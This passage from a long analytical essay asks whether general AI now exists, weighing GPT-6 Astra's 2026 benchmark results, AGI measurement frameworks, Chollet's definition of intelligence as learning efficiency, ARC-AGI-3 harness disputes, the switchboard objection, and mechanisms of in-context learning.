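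Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those tasks involve moving a body. Yet they dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, pointing out that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Story is right that a definition based on human tasks can't drop some of them without a reason. But this inconsistency does little to support the forecast *no general machine*, because a system that could do only the human tasks that need no body would still be far from specialised.

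### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether this model qualified. He was vaguer about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

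Brockman was excited mainly about computer use. Until recently, an engineer had to write a connector for each program a model would operate, and many programs offer no way to write one. A model that can read the screen and work the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any software that a person can. This is a better argument from breadth than a list of subjects, because much paid work now consists of using software.

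Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Those financial ties are a reason to look for better evidence than Huang's word, though they don't make his statement false.

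The two men may have meant different things by AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans". The Next Web reports that Brockman had the second definition in mind and that Huang gave none. Rebecca Johnson, an expert in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the second definition refers to and what the systems should be smarter at. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the same outlet he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but such a failure would show only that Astra doesn't surpass people at everything, since a system can lack some skills that children have and still have enormous breadth.

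### What single models could do in late 2026

The results published with Astra are more informative than the declarations. The table gives some of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scores, along with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Kind of work | Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% |
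| Scientific work on a computer | Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Software and command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Medical questions | HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 58.1% |
| Expert questions, with tools | Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Professional tasks | AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% |

OpenAI used replies from another Claude model for the medical questions that Fable refused to answer, but otherwise each column describes one model. No comparable table existed for any system in 2017, and AlphaGo Zero could not have attempted any of the tests in this one. Astra also scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. On a test of converting printed sheet music for string quartets into digital notation, it scored 0.84, where 1 is a perfect copy, and OpenAI's previous model scored 0.19.

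How broad Astra looks depends on the score we require. It scores above 50% in six of the seven rows, but above 90% in only two. The tests also differ in difficulty, so 58% on one may be a greater achievement than 96% on another. These figures don't measure how well a person would do, although most of the tests cover work that people without special training couldn't do at all.

Astra has gone beyond tests and contributed new results in at least one field, mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved a result on unusually large gaps between primes, including a term that no one had improved in more than 80 years.

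Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased and more capable model generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it, so generating the proof should not be counted among Astra's skills. A correct proof would belong in the third tier that Chen and colleagues described. But it would be weak evidence of the unreleased model's breadth, because OpenAI published no table of that model's scores in other fields.

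### Frameworks for measuring breadth

Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It classifies systems by breadth, as narrow or general, and by performance compared with people. "Emerging" systems are roughly level with an unskilled person, "competent" ones match the median skilled adult, and "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman" ones outperform 90%, 99% and all skilled adults. The paper rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and superhuman, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. Moving a model to a higher rank requires data on how skilled adults perform on a wide range of the same tasks, and such data are scarce.

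*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to collect them. It divides thinking into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. Each system would get a profile showing the share of people it beats on each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten would dominate the median person, in the sense used for systems A, B and C earlier, so nobody would have to decide how much each faculty counts. So far, Burnell and colleagues have drawn profiles only of hypothetical systems. They found good existing tests for some faculties but large gaps in the tests for others, such as attention and learning.

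*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third framework, which does come with scores. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The framework awards up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis.

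| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues counted, in the year that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared AGI achieved. The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted topics and tasks instead, and GPT-4 could discuss almost any topic. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues showed with their 24 problems that the way a tester groups tasks can change which system looks general.

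Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also uses their published scores. Astra would probably score much higher than 57, given its gains in visual tasks such as reading sheet music, but it has no published total.

A score of 100 is also a demanding standard for general intelligence. A blind professor would lose the 10 points for visual processing, and someone with severe amnesia would lose most of those for storing memories, yet we would not call either a narrow specialist. On Daily Nous, David Duffy similarly compared the memory problems of language models to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder in which people struggle to form new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues were describing the full abilities of a healthy, educated adult. *Definitional alignment before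 capability alignment* (2026) is correct that the 2025 models fail this definition, but a machine could fail it and still be far more versatile than Kelly forecast.

The zero scores for storing memories also make it harder to decide what to test. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores memories in its weights or writes them in a scratchpad, as long as it behaves as though it remembers. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they acknowledge that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to detect underlying abilities rather than strategies that compensate for a missing one. The notes should count in a test of what the product can do, but there is reason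 to exclude them from a test of the model's mind.

Tests made for people may also not measure the same things in machines. An adult who repeats a list of 20 digits has shown an exceptional memory, but a model that does so may only have copied them from its prompt. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that a score can accurately describe what happened on a test, but that using it to measure an ability or predict performance elsewhere requires separate evidence.

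### Tests that Astra had and had not taken

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, compared the public evidence on Astra with the tests for general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that none of these tests was generally accepted. Astra had taken many recent benchmarks, including FrontierMath, the computer-use test OSWorld, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize, models from three companies had passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 by November.

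For the older proposals, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. These were Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The society noted that other proposed aspects of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated in Astra either.

Some of the proposals are out of reach for a model that only operates a computer. The coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test requires machines to do the jobs that people are paid for. Astra would not yet pass it for every job, since it met the standard in only 4.8% of attempts at the professional tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark. The society also included a list of ten very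 different tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

An untested ability counts as neither a success nor a failure. The missing tests are a good reason to doubt Huang's unqualified announcement, because it covers every ability. They matter less to the forecast that there will be no general machine, because one well-documented system that works in many different fields is enough to refute it.

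### How the forecasts of narrow AI have fared

Kelly's forecast has failed. It allowed for a system with many modest skills, but Astra solves nearly all the problems on a test of research mathematics and has helped to improve bounds that specialists had worked on for years. Claude Fable 5.1 has similar breadth, so Astra is not an exception.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a more careful forecast in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected developers to automate one task after another, including the tasks involved in AI research, and to offer the results as services. Together, these services could do everything people imagined a superintelligence doing, without anyone building a single general agent. Drexler thus accepted that AI could become both powerful and comprehensive, but he expected the generality to lie in the collection of services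 as a whole.

Drexler's forecast has done better than Kelly's. Companies do sell AI as separate services: Harvey offers legal work, Cognition offers a programming agent called Devin, and Higgsfield offers video production. But all three were testing or using the same general-purpose model, Astra, at its launch. Drexler was right that people would buy AI as specialised services, but mostly wrong that the models behind them would be specialised too. The reason may be that training a leading model is extremely expensive, while adapting one to a new service takes little more than a new prompt and harness.

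Specialised systems still lead in some fields. Stockfish chooses better chess moves than language models do, biologists predict protein structures with AlphaFold and its successors, and the best AI storm forecasts come from networks trained on weather records. These fields all have a huge supply of data or simulated games, a clear measure of success, and inputs that have little to do with language. They support Kelly's view that a specialist will often beat a generalist at a single task, but a machine can still be general if specialists outperform it.

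### The switchboard

The main objection to all this evidence is that a model might be many narrow skills in one package. For example, a switchboard could connect to a thousand programs, each handling one subject, such as tax law, organic chemistry or Spanish verbs. The switchboard would identify the subject of each question and pass it to the right program. If the programs were good enough, this system could match Astra's score in every row of the table above. It would look like one general system to a customer, even though an engineer who inspected it would find a thousand separate narrow programs.

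The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more extreme version of this objection on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, which stores a reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example still shows that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence. The switchboard also shows this, and a rich company could build one.

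Real systems already contain small switchboards. In the "Auto" mode that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, GPT-5 sends some questions to a quick model and others to a slower one that reasons at length. Brockman would not discuss Astra's architecture. But developers of open models publish their weights, so anyone can download one and confirm that a single network answers questions on both law and arithmetic. The literal version of the objection is therefore false for those models. A subtler version could still be true, because training might have produced a thousand separate skills with little in common within the one network.

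Scores on familiar tasks can't settle this, but other evidence could:

- *New tasks.* The switchboard has no program for a subject that its builders left out. A general mind should be able to work out what to do from an explanation or a few examples.
- *Mixed tasks.* A thousand programs form 499,500 pairs, and no company would write a separate program for each. A request to explain a point of tax law through a chess analogy would therefore expose a switchboard that could only pass each question to one program.
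- *Training.* Improving the chemistry program leaves the one for Spanish verbs exactly as it was. If the skills in a model share machinery, training on one kind of task should sometimes improve performance on another.

A defender of the switchboard could propose a better operator, one that breaks a new problem into parts, sends each part to a suitable program and combines the answers. But an operator that could do this for almost any problem would be doing the difficult part of the thinking. It would itself look like a general mind that uses the programs as tools, so the objection works only if the operator is simple.

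The objection may also apply to people. Burnell and colleagues note that the human brain has specialised systems with different but interconnected functions. If specialised parts rule out generality, people may not be general either, as Chollet and LeCun maintain. Generality depends on how the parts cope with something new, which experiments on learning and transfer can test but counting skills cannot.

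Language models have refuted *no general machine* as a forecast about what machines would be able to do. Kelly's stronger prediction, that no single entity will outperform us at everything we do, has not been refuted. If the models turned out to work by routing each task to a separate narrow component, he could also fairly say that engineers had built his society of narrow minds and given it a single interface.

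## General intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A switchboard that routes tasks to a thousand specialized programs would fail at any task its builders had not foreseen. Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence with this kind of failure in mind. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because engineers can produce skill with training data or by building the necessary knowledge into the system. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed millions of practice games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to become good at a new task. By this standard, a system with a huge range of skills could still be unintelligent if it needed an enormous amount of practice to learn each one.

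The definition is consistent with what Chollet wrote in 2017. It measures efficiency over a chosen "scope" of tasks, and he thought the sensible scope for comparing systems with people was the range of tasks that people can learn, so even a very high score would not mean that a system could learn everything.

### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average of GD / (P + E),

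where the average runs over the tasks in the scope. A task counts as zero if the system never reaches a required level of skill. The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over different courses of training. The three quantities are shares of the information needed to solve the task:

- P, for priors, is the share that the system already has at the start.
- E, for experience, is the share that it picks up during training. Repeated or irrelevant data add nothing.
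- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that the training examples leave open, even for a learner that has mastered them perfectly.

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each score 80% on the later levels of a new game. A practises on ten early levels. B practises on 10,000 levels, which cover nearly everything in the test. C practises on the same ten levels as A, but its programmers have already written most of the rules into it.

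| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

A benchmark that recorded only the 80% would rank them equal. On Chollet's measure, A is more than twice as intelligent as C and more than 13 times as intelligent as B.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. As a practical substitute, Chollet created a set of puzzles designed to limit the priors and experience a solver can rely on.

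### From puzzles to games

The puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grids have green lines on a black background, and the second grids are the same, but with every black area enclosed by green filled in yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much. The rules require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

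Language models did badly at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reposted. Even the much larger GPT-4.5 scored about 10%, compared with over 95% for people, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". A whole puzzle fits into a single prompt, so the harness mattered much less for these scores than it did later.

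ARC-AGI-2 used the same format with harder rules. The best entry in the 2025 contest, a purpose-built system, solved 24% of the private puzzles at 20 cents each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial models then did much better with harnesses. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one from the company Poetiq that had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, ran the program, corrected its errors and combined the results of several attempts. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, using a system that ran offline.

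ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run these tests, moved from puzzles to games on 25 March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games. The player receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

In the game cd82, ACTION3 rotates a bucket and ACTION5 dips it in paint or pours the paint out. The player has to discover this, notice a target pattern in the top left corner, and turn and dip the bucket to reproduce the pattern. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models failed completely in the spring. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth move that ACTION3 rotated the bucket and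 saw the paint pour by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 treated the game as a simulation of falling sand.

Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 moves. It relied on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character, which happened to work on that level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets. A score for the first level alone would have made the model look competent even though it had not learned how the game worked, which is the difference between skill and learning that Chollet had in mind.

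### The scores and the harness behind each

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both success and the number of actions. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the number of actions the player took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A critic quoted in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* argued that ARC Prize had designed the method to produce low scores. Squaring does make a slow success score much like a failure, but slowness was not the only problem for the two models in cd82.

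The following table gives the main results from 2026. ARC Prize has not published the hidden games, but anyone can play the 25 public ones.

| Month | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Hidden | Standard | 0.26% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Hidden | Standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
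| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Public | Schema, built for these games | 99.0% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hidden | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | Provider Adapter | 100% |

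The launch figure comes from ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Zeng and colleagues give 0.51%, perhaps because ARC Prize later made the scoring slightly more lenient. The December rows come from ARC Prize's 4 December results, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. These are almost certainly Provider Adapter scores, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 scored much lower with the standard harness. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it.

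### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores come from the same weights. In the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry from one move to the next, and the rest of its private reasoning is discarded. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and summarises the older part when the record becomes too long (compaction).

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple-looking games. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%,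 with one sixth as much output.

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes scores comparable because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. According to eWeek, Chollet had a deeper worry that the intelligence in harnesses is human, because people design the elaborate prompts and procedures that help a model succeed.

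OpenAI defends the adapter by saying that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they are available to all customers and ARC Prize reports them along with the cost.

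By that rule, Schema's 99.0% in July is weaker evidence than Astra's 99.9%. Zeng and colleagues supplied much of the method for learning a new game. They built Schema to make a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and plan with it. They also reran games that scored below 80 with a different model or setting, and kept the higher score.

The adapter is a fairer test of whether Astra can learn than the standard harness. The human players could remember their thoughts from a minute earlier, and they would also have struggled if they had lost them after every move. Keeping earlier thoughts adds no information about the games. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies and for measuring how well a model chooses what to write down.

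The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the first score comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. But its title overstates the harness's role, since Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in the standard harness. With its reasoning kept, Sol scored only 38.3%, and that was on the public games, where it had done better than on the hidden ones.

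The gap is still large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. With the adapter, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and even the run with reasoning off beat every run in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. A little reasoning was worse than none there, perhaps because the model lost its reasoning before it could use it.

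### Comparison with people

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. In the main study, described in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 people came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Each person had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the models.

ARC Prize announced the benchmark by saying that humans score 100%. This means that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person beats them all. In the published records of the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% in July was therefore much closer to ordinary human performance than to the advertised 100%.

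The human baseline for a level is now the median number of actions among players who completed it. This excludes players who got stuck, so the baseline is probably somewhat better than a typical person would manage. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

This result contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that even when a model could finish a game, it would need far more exploration than a person. The foundation now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The companies raised their scores in less than six months. Chollet had expected them to do so eventually, but thought it would be harder and more expensive than with the earlier puzzles, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence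 (AGI) News and Discussions*.

People were much cheaper than Astra, whose 99.9% run cost $18,817. With at most 110 hidden games, that is at least $171 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize adds that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Cost matters to anyone who wants to use such a system, but an expensive learner can still be efficient by Chollet's formula, which counts information rather than money.

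### Practice on similar tasks

Counting actions leaves out most of Chollet's denominator, because it measures what a model learns during the game but not what the model already knew. If a company had trained Astra on thousands of games much like the hidden ones, Astra's action count would make it look like system A even though it was more like system B.

Companies have practised for these tests before. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. The companies' approach to ARC-AGI-2 is described in the Fast Company article as "preemptive brute forcing", which means trying to guess every possible task in advance. By the spring of 2026, people and programs had played ARC-AGI-3 games more than a million times, and the 25 public games give a good idea of what the others are like.

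Hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but developers can still train it on similar games. ARC Prize also has to send the games to the companies' servers to test their models, so the games are not perfectly secret. The 2026 contest avoided that problem because its entries ran offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, according to Faisal, but its team built the system for these games.

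Astra's notes are evidence that it was learning the rules of each game rather than recalling them. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of controls, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned moves. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for the game tu93, then added rules for combat and moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Practice may have taught it this method, but the rules it wrote down were specific to the game. Familiarity can also do harm, since earlier models kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

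Success at games from other designers would be better evidence. OpenAI points to a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and people had written a great deal about the original. A decisive test would need to use many new games in an unfamiliar format, from designers with no connection to ARC, and give the companies no chance to prepare.

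Learning to learn is also a legitimate skill. People who have played many board games pick up the next one faster, and we do not usually call that cheating. However, Chollet's formula would count the useful part of that practice, while the action count leaves it out. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it can master an unfamiliar game quickly, but weaker evidence about how much preparation it needed to do so.

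### Closed games and open problems

The games are also simpler than most of life. ARC Prize says that they have a narrow format and fixed goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can therefore trust a rule after one clear test. A doctor whose patient recovers after taking a drug can't be nearly as sure that the drug worked, because the patient might have recovered anyway. Nothing in the games changes until the player moves, and somebody has already solved every one.

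For these reasons ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. Its other co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. That is reasonable under such a demanding definition, because success at turn-based games is little evidence that a system can learn to calm an angry customer.

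Models have nevertheless handled new problems outside games. Faisal reports that the organisers compared ARC-AGI-3 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude this year. In their view, both depend on finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. They also think leading models can now work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Research mathematics is much harder than recreating a pattern with paint, but it is a closed domain in one respect, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. ARC Prize's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas.

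### How much a model reads

The remaining objection is that the first stage of training uses far more words than a child hears. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 95 million by the age of 13. A model that trains on 10 trillion tokens reads about 7.5 trillion words, nearly 80,000 times as many. If intelligence is efficiency in learning, the child seems to have an overwhelming advantage.

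The comparison leaves out everything else a child experiences. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received more than 100 trillion bytes through them, compared with about 40 trillion in the model's text. But much of what we see is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without any of it. So children do seem to learn language from far less data than language models need.

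A common reply is that pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, corresponds to evolution rather than childhood. Children inherit brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while a model begins with random weights. On this view, a fair comparison starts after pretraining, and at that point Astra learns new games in fewer moves than people do.

The analogy between pretraining and evolution is reasonable when comparing how much searching each does. Evolution tried an immense number of animals, and nobody includes their experience when counting the words a child has heard. The analogy is much weaker when comparing what each passes on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a million megabytes. Genes can give a child a tendency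 to notice objects and faces, but they cannot contain tax law or the rules of Tetris. Pretraining supplies that knowledge too, so it corresponds to evolution combined with years of schooling and a very large library.

Chollet's formula also gives a model the same score whether we count pretraining as experience or as evolution. Suppose pretraining gave a model half of what it needs to know for a game, and playing gave it another fifth. P is 0 and E is 0.7 if we count pretraining as experience, while P is 0.5 and E is 0.2 if we count it as evolution. The sum is 0.7 either way, so counting pretraining as evolution cannot raise the model's score. The comparison with evolution is only a reason to count what people inherit, along with what the adults in ARC Prize's study had learned from decades of life and, in many cases, video games.

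However, the formula counts only information that is relevant to the task, and most of those trillions of words have nothing to do with moving coloured blocks. GPT-4.5 had read an enormous amount and still scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. By contrast, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network that began with random weights and reached 44% on the public puzzles after an hour and a half of training on about 1,000 of them. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network, which searches for short rules with the help of hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. These results suggest that the puzzles require fairly little knowledge, which a system can learn from a small amount of training or a programmer can supply by hand. But neither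 system could discuss a contract or learn a game it had not been built for.

The word count therefore exaggerates the model's disadvantage on any one game, though nobody has measured by how much. The count is more relevant to learning language, where nearly all the text helps the model and children need much less of it.

On this definition, the claim that no machine is general would mean that AI can do only what its builders have prepared it to do. The results on ARC-AGI-3 refute this for games with fixed rules, where several models can learn an unfamiliar task from about as much experience as a person needs. They don't refute the narrower claim that no machine yet learns as efficiently as people across the whole range of human skills, once we count everything that went into its training.

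## Learning a new task from the prompt

The same rule turns each of the first three words below into a code. The reader's task is to work out the code for the fourth.

- river → r5r
- tin → t3n
- orange → o6e
- candle → ?

The answer is c6e, which combines the first letter, the number of letters in the word, and the last letter. When a language model does a new task like this from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, researchers call it in-context learning. GPT-6 Astra did a long and elaborate version of this when it learned the ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them.

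The puzzle resembles a code that programmers use. They shorten "internationalization" to i18n, where 18 counts only the letters left out, so "candle" would be c4e. A model that merely recognised this code and applied it would get the puzzle wrong. Researchers disagree about how often models rely on familiar patterns like this, and so about whether a prompt can teach a new skill or only select an old one. This matters for the switchboard objection because a simple switchboard can only choose among the programs it already has.

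### What GPT-3 showed

Before 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put examples in GPT-3's prompt, typically 10 to 100, without changing the model's weights. On the trivia quiz TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of the best models that were trained specifically for the quiz and, like GPT-3, answered without looking anything up.

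A trivia quiz mostly tests what a model already knows, but GPT-3 could also unscramble words, remove random symbols from a word, and use an invented word in a sentence after reading one definition. This surprised people because its developers had trained it only to predict text, and an earlier attempt to specify tasks through the prompt had scored just 4% on a set of real search questions. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones, which suggested that the ability would keep improving.

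Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training.

### What happens inside the network

The simplest known mechanism for learning from the prompt is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic described in the early 2020s. An attention head is a component that lets the network use information from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Zorvan Pell" and later repeats "Zorvan". An induction head locates the earlier "Zorvan" and makes the word that followed it, "Pell", more likely. This works for names that never appeared in the training text, so the head carries out a small procedure rather than recalling a fact. But copying can't explain c6e, which appears nowhere in the puzzle.

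Other researchers found a more abstract mechanism in 2023, which they called task vectors or function vectors. In a typical experiment, they gave a model several lists of opposites, such as "hot → cold", and recorded the activity of certain parts of the network as a list of numbers. They then added those numbers to the network's activity while it processed a single word without any examples. The model became much more likely to output that word's opposite. It had evidently condensed the examples into a signal for "give the opposite". This looks more like selecting a skill than learning one, since the model had already learned the opposites in training.

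Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model learns from the examples in a prompt by inferring a hidden concept that they share. Models learn to make such inferences in training because knowing what kind of document they are reading helps them predict its next word. Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset of documents based on hidden concepts, and networks trained on it did learn from examples in the prompt. Like large models, these networks were sensitive to the order of the examples.

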